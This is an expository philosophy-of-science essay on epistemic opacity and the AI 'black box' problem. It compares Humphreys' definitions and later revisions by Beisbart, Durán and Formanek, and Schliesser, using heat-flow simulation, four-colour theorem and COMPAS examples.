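# Epistemic opacity and the Black Box problem in AI

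## Two terms for computation that people cannot follow

Epistemic opacity is a term from the philosophy of science that Paul Humphreys (1950–2022), a philosopher at the University of Virginia, introduced for computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of the steps that matter to its result. The Black Box problem is the popular name for the fact that people, often including the engineers who built an AI system, do not know how or why it produces its outputs. Some writers treat the two terms as synonyms, but they have separate histories, and the people who brought them into use meant different things by them.

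### Simulations and neural networks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. According to an older version of the entry, the program takes the values of all the system's variables at some time t and calculates their values at t+1, then uses those to calculate the values at t+2, and so on. For weather, the variables might be temperature, pressure and wind at each point of a grid, and the program calculates each step using a simplified form of the equations that physicists accept for moving air.

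Scientists mostly run simulations because they cannot solve the equations with pencil and paper. A simple formula describes a pendulum making small swings. No such formula is available when a second pendulum hangs from the first, so a computer has to calculate the motion over many small intervals of time. Other simulations start from rules of behaviour instead of equations. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation places squares of two colours on a chessboard and gives each a preference about its neighbours; even mild preferences lead to a fully segregated board. Monte Carlo simulations use random numbers. For example, one can estimate π by dropping objects at random onto a square with a circle inscribed in it, since the share that lands in the circle comes close to π/4.

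In all these cases a person wrote the rule for each step, but there are too many steps for people to follow. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) gives the example of HadCM3, a climate model of the British Met Office. A run might end in one figure, such as a 0.44-metre rise in global sea level, and no one could check by hand all the computations that lead to it.

People do not write a neural network's rule in the same sense. In an essay for Eurozine, the German writer Kathrin Passig illustrates the older method with a program she wrote in 2008 to spot spammers on Twitter. It checked, for example, whether more than 17 of an account's last 20 tweets contained a link, and whether the account's description included words like "free" or "bargain". Each yes added a point, each no subtracted one, and the program treated anyone with three or more points as a spammer. Passig had decided herself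 how much each answer should count. In machine learning, the computer finds those settings by trial, error and adjustment on examples whose right answers people already know.

A neural network consists of many simple units, usually in layers, each of which passes a number on to the next layer. A unit that receives the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on computes

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where f is some fixed, simple function (one common choice replaces negative totals with zero). The numbers w₁, w₂ and b are the weights, taking the word broadly enough to include the constant b. At the start they are typically random. During training, the computer runs an example through the network, measures the error E in the final output, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that makes the error smaller:

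new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error grows as that weight grows, and η is a small number that sets the size of the shift. The computer repeats this over many examples. Engineers choose the layout of the network, the examples and the training rule, but not the weights, of which a large language model has billions. Passig could have explained why her program deducted a point for the word "free", but nobody can give such a reason for the value of a single weight.

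The two techniques also suit different jobs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, scientists mostly run simulations where they have established theory and some understanding of the causes, and often turn to machine learning where they lack both. The division is not strict, since some climate scientists use neural networks inside their simulations to represent cloud processes too small for the grid.

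### "Black box", from sealed equipment to machine learning

The phrase "black box" seems to go back to the Second World War. *Looking inside the black box* (2025), a study of the expression by researchers in Karlsruhe and Tübingen, repeats the historian Philipp von Hilgers' account that British physicists hid a new magnetron, the part that made high-performance radar possible, in a sealed black metal box and sent it to the United States by way of Canada. Engineers were already beginning to specify what an instrument should do before considering what was in the box, as the mathematician Norbert Wiener described in a letter of June 1942 quoted in Wikipedia's article *Black box*.

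Wiener later founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, where the black box became a method. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Black Box Method* describes it as a way of investigating a complex object without assuming anything about its insides. In the model case, an engineer has to work out what a sealed piece of equipment does, or how it might be wired, without opening it. The British cyberneticist Ross Ashby covered the subject in full in 1956. According to *The Black Box*, a summary of Ashby's chapter, the experimenter should treat the box as if it had just fallen from a flying saucer, then act on it, observe it, and ask which properties of its contents this method can and cannot reveal.

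Mario Bunge, a physicist and philosopher, turned the idea of a black box into a general mathematical theory in 1963. The theory treats a system only as a relation between inputs and outputs. The output may depend on the input in complicated, disproportionate ways, but Bunge also worked through simple cases, such as boxes that transmit their input perfectly, damp it or amplify it. The box could be physical, biological or social. Bunge called the theory superficial because it ignored both the structure of the box and the nature of the stimuli, and he wanted to find out what such an approach could and could not achieve. The theory does not imply that the contents are unknowable, or even unknown. An engineer who has built an amplifier can still treat it as a black box when the wiring does not matter to the job.

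The more pessimistic sense is nearly as old. In a chapter on the black box in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), the Polish writer Stanisław Lem predicted that cybernetics would produce devices whose structure no one would understand. Wiener had raised a related worry in 1960. He thought people might be able to understand any machine they make, but so slowly that their criticism would come long after it could be useful. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum devoted a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to "incomprehensible programs". Large teams built these programs over many years, and most of the programmers had left by the time anyone relied on them.

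These two lines met in 1987, when the German magazine *Der Spiegel* brought Weizenbaum together with a more optimistic colleague, Klaus Haefner. In the English translation of *Der Spiegel's 1987 interview with Joseph Weizenbaum*, the interviewer remarks that programmers often cannot check the complicated operations of programs they wrote themselves, so they fall back on the "black box" model and ask only which results follow from which inputs. Ashby and Bunge had treated this model as a method, but here it is a last resort. Haefner agrees that people keep building systems too complicated to understand, and says that a computer that behaves unpredictably is dangerous.

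Passig suspects that the interviewer got the idea from Weizenbaum, who had complained to another magazine that year about the opacity of large systems. Weizenbaum's example was Globus, a simulation of the world economy that did not involve machine learning. The program had about ten thousand lines, and he thought no one could ever properly understand it.

Press reports later helped popularize the phrase as a description of machine learning. In 2008 *The New York Times* reported on the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations, and wrote that the program of one contestant, Chris Volinsky, had become a black box even to its makers. When Passig later asked Volinsky whether this was fair, he said it was, as the final solution combined more than 800 models. By 2016 magazines were reporting that deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) had produced computer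 systems that people no longer fully understood. Passig objects to the "no longer", and the record from Wiener to Weizenbaum supports her objection. That record is weaker evidence that the old and new problems are of the same kind, since somebody once had a reason for each line of Globus. The expression has meanwhile spread to politics and finance, in several distinct senses.

### "Epistemic opacity" and the place of humans in science

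Humphreys' term has a shorter history, and for most of that time he was the only one developing it. Beisbart traces the idea to a chapter on numerical experimentation that Humphreys contributed in 1994 to a volume on the philosopher Patrick Suppes. It is uncertain how much of the idea was in place by then. The philosopher Eric Schliesser, who has done much to bring Humphreys to a wider audience, admits in *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* that he has not been able to read Humphreys' first treatment and is unsure when Humphreys fully grasped his own view.

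Humphreys' book *Extending Ourselves* (2004) clearly contains the idea. In a passage that Beisbart quotes, it describes the relation between the first and last states of many simulations as opaque because most of the steps are "not open to direct inspection and verification". In a review of the book, Thagard reports two sources of this opacity. A computation may run too fast for people to follow in detail, or there may be no explicit algorithm that links inputs to outputs. Thagard, who builds computer models of the mind, also remarks that connectionist models (an older name for neural networks) gave "somewhat opaque results" in the 1980s. He thus applied the word to the results of neural networks early on, although most of the book's examples are simulations in physics.

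Philosophers now quote the definition of epistemic opacity from Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. It makes opacity relative to a particular agent at a particular time. The paper also defines a stronger form, essential epistemic opacity, for cases where the agent's nature makes the relevant knowledge impossible. Humphreys was responding to Frigg and Reiss, who had argued in *The Philosophy of Simulation* that simulations raise "few if any new philosophical problems".

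Frigg and Reiss rejected four claims from the literature as either false or not new: that simulations create a parallel world for experiments, that they require a new theory of knowledge, that they require a new account of how models relate to the world, and that simulating is a distinct kind of activity between theory and experiment. They usually argued that more familiar scientific methods share the same feature. For example, if simulations create parallel worlds, so do scientists who give mice cancer to learn about people or test a scale model of a wing in a wind tunnel. Frigg and Reiss did not deny that simulations raise some new problems, but held that these were "mostly of a mathematical or psychological, not philosophical nature".

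Humphreys did not defend the first claim, which he had never held, but he defended the rest. His main reply was that computational science pushes humans away from the centre of knowledge. Locke, Berkeley, Hume and Reid all wrote about what human beings can know, and nearly all later philosophers of science still treated science as something that humans carry out and whose results humans possess. Humphreys argued that in a growing number of fields there are now better authorities than humans. People therefore face what he called the "anthropocentric predicament" of having to understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities. He confined the argument to the present "hybrid" situation, in which machines do part of the science and people must still make sense of the results, and distinguished it from a future in which machines do all of the science.

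Humphreys listed opacity first among four features of computational science that he thought raised new questions. No human can examine and justify every element of the computation behind a simulation. He maintained that before the 1940s, theoretical science could not automate the process of getting from theory to application in a way that made parts of it completely inaccessible to people. Large research teams had already produced work that no one member understood as a whole. Humphreys acknowledged the similarity but held that opacity in computation has very different sources.

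Humphreys used "opacity" to describe people's inability to follow the steps from a model to its result, as his exchange with Frigg and Reiss shows. Frigg and Reiss compared the single pendulum with the double pendulum and pointed out that the terms of the equation mean the same in both cases. They argued that even if mathematicians invented new functions that solved the harder equation exactly, the relation between model and world would stay the same. Humphreys disagreed, arguing that an exact solution would remove the opacity between the model and its application. In his usage, two people could agree completely on what a model means while neither could follow the steps to its result.

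Humphreys also dismissed appeals to what a computer might do in principle. Frigg and Reiss had imagined one that calculates every state instantly. Humphreys called this a fantasy and noted that a weather model is useless for prediction if it takes a million years to run.

Whether Humphreys or Frigg and Reiss had the stronger argument depends largely on what counts as philosophical. Frigg and Reiss do not mention opacity, as Humphreys complains, but it seems to fit their "psychological" category, because people think slowly and cannot hold millions of steps in mind. Humphreys would answer that the theory of knowledge has always been about human minds, so a change in what those minds can check is a change in its subject. He conceded that he had no general test for what makes a question philosophical, and that nothing in philosophy is entirely new. The case for novelty is therefore weaker than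 the case that opacity exists, which later writers have seldom disputed. Beisbart notes that most of them have instead tried to show that simulations can serve their purpose despite opacity.

### The claim that connects them

Humphreys' 2009 paper barely discusses artificial intelligence. He mentions a collection on "android epistemology" as one of the few exceptions to the human-centred tradition, then sets it aside because it focuses on artificial intelligence and does not address the central issues of computational science. But his definition refers only to "a process", and other philosophers have since applied it to machine learning.

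Schliesser does so in the essay *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2 March 2026). It was prompted by an interview with the mathematician Terence Tao about AI systems that give the answer to a mathematical problem without the process that led to it. According to Schliesser, Humphreys saw some thirty years ago that the debates about Monte Carlo simulations might also bear on neural networks. Physicists had kept using simulations that were inscrutable in practice, so a network's inscrutability need not be an objection to its usefulness either.

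Schliesser then writes that recent scholars call the inscrutability of AI "the Black Box problem", and that Humphreys' term describes "one of the key aspects" of it. He also uses the name "Humphreys opacity", which he paraphrases as a responsible person's inability to survey, in time, the steps from a known input to a known and desirable output. He thinks this ignorance is mainly a matter of cost, but allows that in some cases it may be due to the process itself.

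Calling opacity "one of the key aspects" of AI's inscrutability is a weaker claim than calling the two "the same thing", because there may be other aspects that Humphreys' term does not cover. Schliesser also says that opacity is not peculiar to AI, since human minds are often opaque to one another in the same sense and a government cannot survey a whole nation's population in real time. The essay leaves open how far the two terms overlap, including whether showing that a system is epistemically opaque also shows that it is a black box, and whether the reverse holds.

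## Applying Humphreys' definition to a particular system

Humphreys worded his definition of epistemic opacity in three ways, one in 2004 and two in 2009, and the same system can be opaque under one wording but not another. Anyone applying the definition to a particular system therefore has to choose a wording first. Later philosophers have proposed revisions, mostly because they found it unclear what a person would have to know for a process not to be opaque.

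### The wordings of 2004 and 2009

In his 2004 description, from *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys wrote that the relation between the first and last states of many simulations is opaque because most steps are "not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted by Beisbart). This wording mentions no person or time. It also requires most steps to be inaccessible, so a simulation with only a few such steps would not fit it. Philosophers still use the description. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), for example, adopts it to argue that simulations of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, are opaque.

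In 2009 Humphreys gave two definitions of epistemic opacity that apply to processes in general. Under the weaker one, a process is opaque to an agent X at a time t exactly when X does not yet know "all of the epistemically relevant elements". The stronger one covers exactly those cases where knowing them all is "impossible, given the nature of X", and Humphreys calls such a process essentially opaque to X.

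To put this in symbols, let R(e) mean that e is an epistemically relevant element of the process P, and let K(X, t, e) mean that X knows e at time t. Then:

P is opaque to X at t ⇔ ∃e (R(e) ∧ ¬K(X, t, e))

P is essentially opaque to X ⇔ ¬◇∀e (R(e) → K(X, e))

In words, P is opaque to X if there is at least one relevant element that X does not know. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature rules out X knowing every relevant element. (◇ means "it is possible, given X's nature, that".) The order of the symbols matters because essential opacity requires only that X cannot know all the elements together, and each might still be easy to know. For example, a person can check any single addition in a large simulation but not all of them.

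In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro points out that essential opacity is a special case of the weaker kind, since an agent who can never know all the relevant elements does not know them all now. He also reads the weaker definition as giving only a sufficient condition for opacity. That seems to be a mistake, because "just in case" normally means "if and only if". It would also have the awkward result that someone who knew every relevant element still could not conclude that the process was transparent.

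The two definitions are easy to confuse. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes a shortened version from 2011 that combines the weaker definition's reference to an agent and a time with the word "impossible" from the stronger one. A reader who saw only that version would think that people can never come to know an opaque process. Under the weaker definition of 2009, they sometimes can, perhaps within hours.

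Under the weaker definition, a system is opaque to anyone who does not know all of its relevant elements. Someone who knows 99,999 of 100,000 elements is therefore in the same class as someone who knows none. Humphreys seems to have noticed this, since he invites readers in a footnote to construct their own definitions of "partially" and "fully" opaque.

San Pedro develops the idea of degrees with the example of a pendulum. For swings of any size, the angle θ obeys

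d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

where L is the pendulum's length and g the acceleration due to gravity. San Pedro leaves this equation to a computer. For small swings sin θ is very close to θ, and the equation then has the solution θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t), where θ₀ is the starting angle. A physicist can follow every step to that formula on paper. San Pedro concludes that expert knowledge can reduce a simulation's opacity, in this case to nothing. He also considers the objection that the physicist is no longer dealing with a computer simulation at all. His answer depends on a broad sense of "simulation", which includes choosing and simplifying the model. But under Humphreys' definition opacity belongs to a process, and the physicist has replaced one process with another. The original computation is as opaque as it was.

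### Four blanks to fill

To apply the 2009 definition, a user has to fill four blanks: the process, the agent, the time and the relevant elements.

The process should be a particular run of a program. Humphreys thought it a category mistake to call code in a file a simulation, because code is a simulation only while it runs. San Pedro adds that equations and algorithms are not opaque in themselves. Calling a climate model opaque is therefore shorthand for a claim about what happens when someone runs it. Anyone applying the definition also has to decide where the process starts and ends, for example whether it includes data collection.

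The agent might be the programmer, the customer or an inspector, and what is opaque to one may not be opaque to another. Humphreys often calls simulations opaque without mentioning an agent. Beisbart suggests reading such remarks as referring to a human being, or a scientist, of average ability. Opacity also depends on whether the agent may use a computer to do the checking, which was disputed in the case of the four-colour theorem.

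The time matters because people learn. San Pedro observes that a process can be opaque to someone at one time and transparent to them later. Essential opacity is not relative to a time, since he assumes that an agent's nature stays the same.

The relevant elements are the hardest to specify. Humphreys says only that they depend on the kind of process, and gives two comparisons. One mathematician may regard a step in a proof as a relevant part of the justification, while another finds it too trivial to include. Philosophers have also long disagreed over whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what happens inside it to trust what it displays. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), which applies the definition to artificial intelligence, notes that Humphreys does not analyse the notion further. The paper then fills it in to suit its own purposes. This flexibility is convenient,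 but two people could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is opaque.

### One simulation under four descriptions

A small example shows how much depends on the choice of elements. Suppose a program simulates how heat spreads along an insulated metal rod. It keeps track of the temperature at 100 points on the rod and advances through 1,000 time steps. At each step it replaces the temperature uᵢ at point i according to the rule

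new uᵢ = uᵢ + r × (uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁)

where uᵢ₋₁ and uᵢ₊₁ are the temperatures of the two neighbouring points and r is a fixed number that reflects the metal, the spacing of the points and the length of the time step. If r is 0.25, a point at 22 degrees with neighbours at 20 and 30 degrees changes to 22 + 0.25 × (20 − 44 + 30) = 23.5 degrees. At the ends of the rod, the program uses the end point's own temperature in place of the missing neighbour. The whole run consists of 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 such updates.

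At noon on Monday an engineer has the program, the starting temperatures and the final ones. Is the run opaque to her?

| Elements of the run | How many | What it would take to know them all | Opaque to her at noon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call to a solver | 1 | Reading the input, the equation and the output | No |
| States of the whole rod | 1,000 | Looking at 1,000 temperature curves, almost three hours at ten seconds each | Yes, but not by evening |
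| Updates of single points | 100,000 | Redoing each by hand, about 830 hours at 30 seconds each | Yes, for about five months of full-time work |
| Machine instructions | A million, if each update takes ten | About 8,300 hours at the same speed | Yes, for about four years |

Every row describes the same run. The difference between rows comes partly from the number of elements and partly from the meaning of "know". The 1,000 curves contain the same 100,000 temperatures that the updates produce, so by evening the engineer has seen every number in the run, but she has not checked that each number follows from the ones before it. Beisbart makes the related complaint that Humphreys does not say whether knowing an element requires knowing that it exists, what function it has, what its inputs and outputs are, or whether its result is correct.

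None of the rows is a clear case of essential opacity, because a persistent person could work through even the last one. A climate model would be a better candidate.

Beisbart lists similar ways of dividing up a computation and uses them to pose a dilemma for Humphreys. If the elements are large, such as the solver call or the states of the rod, they seem relevant, but there are few enough for a scientist to know them, so the simulation is not opaque. If the elements are small, such as single additions, no one can know them all, but it is doubtful that they are all relevant. If some are irrelevant, failing to know them all does not make the simulation opaque either. Humphreys wanted to say that simulations are opaque, but his definition supports this only if the elements are both relevant and too numerous to know.

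Some of Humphreys' own remarks make his definition harder to apply. In 2004 he said that leaving out details can improve understanding, and his comparison with instruments suggests that a user may not need to know the details at all. Making relevance depend on what the agent cares about would not help much because, as Beisbart points out, a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who took no interest in its parts.

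However, a single small update can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on when it happens and how accurate the answer has to be. Suppose a fault adds one degree to the temperature in the middle of the rod at the first step. With r at 0.25, the extra heat spreads out, and by the end of the run it leaves no point as much as 0.02 degrees too warm. If the same fault happens at the last step, one final temperature is wrong by a whole degree. The engineer therefore cannot dismiss all 100,000 updates just because each is small, but it is not obvious that she needs to know every one of them.

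### Checking every step of a justification

Durán and Formanek had already proposed a solution in *Grounds for trust* (2018). They argue that a process with epistemically relevant elements must be more than a sequence of physical events, and they treat it as a justification, meaning an argument with premises, steps and a conclusion. The relevant elements are the steps of the argument. For the rod, the premises are the starting temperatures and the update rule, and the conclusion is the list of final temperatures.

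They then replace "know" with two conditions. The agent must have access to the steps, which she lacks if the computer produces and discards them too fast for her to keep up. She must also be able to survey them, meaning check them against a set of rules. In their final version, a process is opaque to X at t if and only if X "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps of the justification.

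Taken literally, this wording requires that the agent both lack access to the steps and be unable to survey them. An engineer with a complete printout of the 100,000 updates has access to all of them, so the run would not be opaque to her, even though she could never check the printout by Friday. Durán and Formanek cannot have meant that, because they say that an agent with full access would usually still be unable to check every step. Also, under their version of essential opacity, it is impossible for the agent both to have access to the steps and to be able to survey them, so failing at either is enough. The simple version is best read the same way.

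How much a single step can cover depends on what the agent already knows. Durán and Formanek give the example of a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits. Someone who knows how it works can take its result as justified without tracing its internal workings each time. A machine-code program that displays "hello world" is not opaque to someone who also knows the rest of the hardware, because they can justify every step. The philosopher Julian Newman had gone further and argued that well-designed software is not opaque, because its modular structure lets people find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek reply that good design itself creates some opacity, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one level from people who work at another.

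Beisbart agrees that this repair escapes his dilemma. It no longer matters how the engineer divides the run into steps, because she cannot check the whole run by hand however she divides it. If she describes it as one call to a solver, the run has only one step, but she cannot check that step without examining the computations inside it. It is also now clear that, under the repair, what she would have to know about each step is that it is correct.

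Durán and Formanek call a justification surveyable if it is finite in length and someone can check it in finite time. Every program that eventually stops meets that condition if the checker has long enough, so the condition rules out such programs only because, as they add, the limits depend on the agent. For humans, these limits include time and mental capacity, but Durán and Formanek give no figure. Five months might be too long for an engineer but acceptable for a mathematician.

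The repair also covers only the step from the model to its output. The final temperatures might follow from the update rule even though the real rod loses heat to the air, which the rule ignores. Beisbart thinks Durán and Formanek overlook this distinction. He also complains that they have merely renamed a known problem, since simulation scientists already call the task of showing that a program solves its equations correctly "verification" and know that they cannot do it by hand. This second complaint seems less serious. Someone who has to judge a system may even benefit if "opaque" refers to a problem that engineers recognise. Durán and Formanek spend most of their paper arguing that people can justifiably believe the results of a reliable process, even if that process is opaque.

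### Surveyability and the four-colour theorem

Durán and Formanek took the idea of surveyability from a debate about mathematics. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions have the same colour. Its proofs suppose that some maps need five colours and consider the smallest one. Mathematicians draw up an "unavoidable" set of configurations, at least one of which must occur in that map. They then show that every configuration in the set is "reducible", meaning roughly that if four colours are enough for the map without it, they are enough for the map with it. So no map needs five colours.

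In 1879 Alfred Kempe thought he could prove the four-colour theorem with six configurations, but 11 years later Percy Heawood found a mistake. The proof that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed in 1976 needed 1,482, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), and they used a computer to show that each was reducible. A simpler proof in 1997 needed 633. In March 2026 a team that included Carsten Thomassen and Mikkel Thorup posted a proof that uses 8,202 and yields a much faster method of colouring maps. Thomassen told the magazine that he would still like a proof without a computer.

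The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Secco and Pereira (2017) reconstruct his argument in *Proofs Versus Experiments*. Traditionally, a proof is convincing, surveyable and formalizable. Appel and Haken's proof is convincing and formalizable, but it is not surveyable, because no one could verify the computer's calculations in a lifetime. Mathematicians rely on the machine instead, and their confidence in it rests on experience. Tymoczko concluded that using computers brings experiments into mathematics, and that people know the theorem only a posteriori, as they know the results of natural science.

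Paul Teller objected in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof that Teller cannot follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and so is one that a computer produces by ordinary methods. Worries about errors concern whether the proof is correct. According to Beisbart, Teller also held that Appel and Haken did survey all the configurations, with a computer's help.

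Teller's distinction between a proof and its checking does little to weaken the idea of opacity, because Humphreys' definition is about what an agent knows, and a computation can be correct even if nobody can check it. Humphreys thought it unfortunate that the early debate about computers in mathematics had been distracted by the question of whether they introduce a new sense of "proof".

The claim that Appel and Haken surveyed the configurations with a computer is more troublesome. If that counts as surveying, an engineer might survey her simulation by having a second program check it, and much of the opacity would disappear. Georges Gonthier later used a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, to verify a version of the entire proof more thoroughly than any person could. This does not help by Tymoczko's standard, because a machine again did the checking. Beisbart leaves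 open whether the agent in a definition of opacity could be a human and a machine together. Anyone who applies the definition has to decide this when specifying the agent.

Secco and Pereira find that Tymoczko uses "survey" loosely, sometimes for taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes for checking it step by step. They recommend Otto Bradley Bassler's distinction between local and global surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can verify each step, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp why those steps are enough to prove the theorem. A mathematician who cannot check all 1,482 configurations can still understand why the theorem follows if they are all reducible. Likewise, the engineer understands why 100,000 correct updates would give the right final temperatures. When Durán and Formanek call a process opaque, they mean that the agent cannot survey it locally.

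People also disagree about which kind of checking deserves more trust. Appel recalled that at an early talk on the proof, listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was right, while those under forty could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were correct.

### Susan and the sea level

Beisbart's own objection to all these definitions is that someone could check every step of a simulation and still find it opaque. He imagines a super-scientist called Susan who knows all the relevant details of a simulation's computations and has checked that they are correct. According to Beisbart, she may still lack understanding. She may know that a variable v is larger than 1 at some step, and that v was larger than 0.8 one step earlier, without grasping that the earlier value is the reason for the later one. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of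 the computations had gone wrong.

The point about reasons is not entirely convincing. To check a step, Susan has to work out the new value from the old ones, so it seems she would know what the new value depends on. The point about what would have happened is stronger, because checking a million steps that did occur does not tell her how a different set of steps would have ended. A defender of Humphreys could reply that the connections between steps are themselves relevant elements, so Susan does not know all the relevant elements. But then the definition would need an account of relevance even more urgently.

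Beisbart's main example is the climate model HadCM3's projection that sea level would rise by 0.44 metres from 1990 to 2100. One could explain why the simulation gave this figure through the physics of the computer's circuits, the computations, or the model of the climate. No one could know the first two explanations in full. The third is much easier to know, because a scientist needs to know only the model's initial state, the laws that govern it, and that the program solves the equations well enough. Beisbart therefore thinks it is not too hard to *know* why the simulation gave 0.44 metres.

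Understanding why is much harder. Beisbart borrows an account by the philosopher Alison Hills, in which a person who understands a result can also reason about similar cases. The scientist would have to be able to infer how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently, or which change to the model would give 0.32 metres instead of 0.44, and scientists cannot do this in their heads or on paper.

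Climate scientists often rerun a simulation with different settings, but Beisbart argues that a result can be opaque even if people can overcome the difficulty with some effort. He cites a 2011 measurement in which a low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours on a single processor to simulate one month of climate. At that speed, simulating the 110 years from 1990 to 2100 would take 220 days for each change in settings. Repeated runs may give scientists a feeling for how the model behaves, but Beisbart expects that they will more often learn which direction a figure would move than by how much.

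He therefore starts from the everyday meaning of "opaque" and treats opacity as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. A use of a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcome arose. He assumes these scientists built the simulation or experiment themselves and are looking at the outcome of their first run. The method as a whole is opaque to the extent that its typical uses are.

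A run of the heat-flow program is opaque to the engineer in Durán and Formanek's sense, because she cannot check 100,000 updates in any reasonable time. But in Beisbart's sense it is much less opaque than a run of a climate model, even one with the same number of steps, because the heat-flow update rule is simple enough that she can immediately answer many questions about other cases. For example, she can tell that raising every starting temperature by five degrees would raise every final temperature by five degrees, and that doubling all the starting temperatures would double the final ones.

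Beisbart's definition allows for degrees, which Humphreys' does not, and it applies to experiments as well as computations. It also explains why opacity hampers scientists even when a result is correct, since someone who understands how a result arose can find errors in the program more easily and may learn something about the real climate. But it does not refer to a particular agent or time. It describes how hard a method is for average scientists at the start, so an engineer who wants to know whether a run is opaque to her today needs something like Humphreys' definition. Beisbart also leaves it to the context how much difficulty makes a method opaque without qualification. Because he combines knowledge and understanding, a person can have excellent grounds for believing a result that is still highly opaque in his sense.

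### Schliesser's paraphrase, clause by clause

Schliesser's paraphrase changes the definition in a different direction, towards people who have to make decisions, and differs from the 2009 version in almost every part. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* described opacity as an inability to "surveil or verify" the steps of a computation, and warned that this was not a strict definition. A later post, *On How the Division of Intellectual Labor Becomes Self-Undermining*, added time, responsibility and the value of the output. By March 2026 Schliesser was describing Humphreys opacity as the inability "to surveil the steps of a process" that leads from a known input to a "known and desirable" output, where the surveillance has to happen "in a timely manner to the decision-maker or responsible agent".

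Humphreys defines opacity by what the agent does not know, whereas Schliesser defines it by what the agent is unable to do. If the engineer could look through the 1,000 curves this afternoon but has not done so, the run is opaque to her in Humphreys' sense but, if this afternoon is soon enough, not in Schliesser's. Schliesser's version is also weaker than essential opacity, because a person may be unable to do something for reasons unrelated to human nature, such as a shortage of money.

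Schliesser writes "the steps" where Humphreys writes "all of the epistemically relevant elements". This avoids the difficult word "relevant", but the engineer still has to decide whether a step is a state of the rod or a single update, and whether surveying most of the steps would be enough.

Under Humphreys' definition, a process can be opaque to an agent who does not know its input or output. If a company refuses to reveal which data its program uses, for example, the process can be opaque to customers, but Schliesser's wording does not cover this case.

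Humphreys' definition also sets no condition on the quality of the output, so a simulation that produces worthless numbers can be just as opaque as a good one. Schliesser requires the output to be desirable, or "truthful, useful, beautiful, etc.", but does not apply this requirement consistently. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, worries about what happens when a process that includes a large language model fails and investigators cannot work out which instructions or internal states caused the unexpected output. He calls this Humphreys opacity too, although nobody desired the output. Desirability is probably better understood as the reason people accept opacity than as a condition for it.

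Humphreys' t is a date at which the agent either knows the elements or does not, while Schliesser's "timely manner" is a deadline. If the engineer needs about five months to check all the updates, the run is opaque to her on Monday under Humphreys' definition, whatever happens later. Under Schliesser's, whether the run is opaque depends on whether she has to decide this week or next year. Taking her deadline into account seems to be in the spirit of Humphreys, who cared about what people can do in practice, but his definition does not include it.

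Humphreys' agent can be anyone, but Schliesser's is the person who has to decide or answer for the result. A reader of the June essay asked sarcastically whether Humphreys opacity also applies to televisions, refrigerators and MRI machines, since he did not know how any of them worked. Schliesser answered that opacity is relative to the responsible agent, so it depends on the circumstances. A refrigerator may well be opaque to its owner by Humphreys' definition. In Schliesser's version, the owner's ignorance matters only if the owner is responsible for how the refrigerator works, and that responsibility usually belongs to a manufacturer or repairer.

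In a footnote to the same essay, Schliesser calls Humphreys opacity "just a species of epistemic opacity", although the main text treats the two terms as names for the same thing. The footnote is closer to the truth, since many processes are opaque to people who have no responsibility for them. But it is not quite right under Humphreys' 2009 definition of epistemic opacity, because a manager might be unable to survey a process in time and still know all of its relevant elements. A trustworthy colleague might have reported them, or the steps the manager cannot survey might not be relevant.

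## Working out what a black box claim says

Someone who calls a system a black box may mean at least five things:

- its owner keeps the workings secret
- the user lacks the training to read them
- the system is too complex for anyone to follow
- nobody can explain a given decision to the person it affects
- an analyst has chosen to ignore what is inside

A system can be a black box in one of these senses but not in the others, and not all of the senses imply that it is epistemically opaque.

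In the best-known classification, from a 2016 paper on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the complexity of machine learning algorithms at scale. She separated them because they call for different remedies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies the same principle to AI governance and proposes six forms.

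### Secrets and missing skills

The usual example of secrecy is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit further crimes. Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, recounts the case of Eric Loomis, whom police in Wisconsin arrested in 2013 after a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a stolen car. Before sentencing him, the court ordered a COMPAS assessment, which produces scores from one to ten based on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, treats the algorithm as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how it calculated his scores. The judge cited the scores in justifying a six-year prison sentence.

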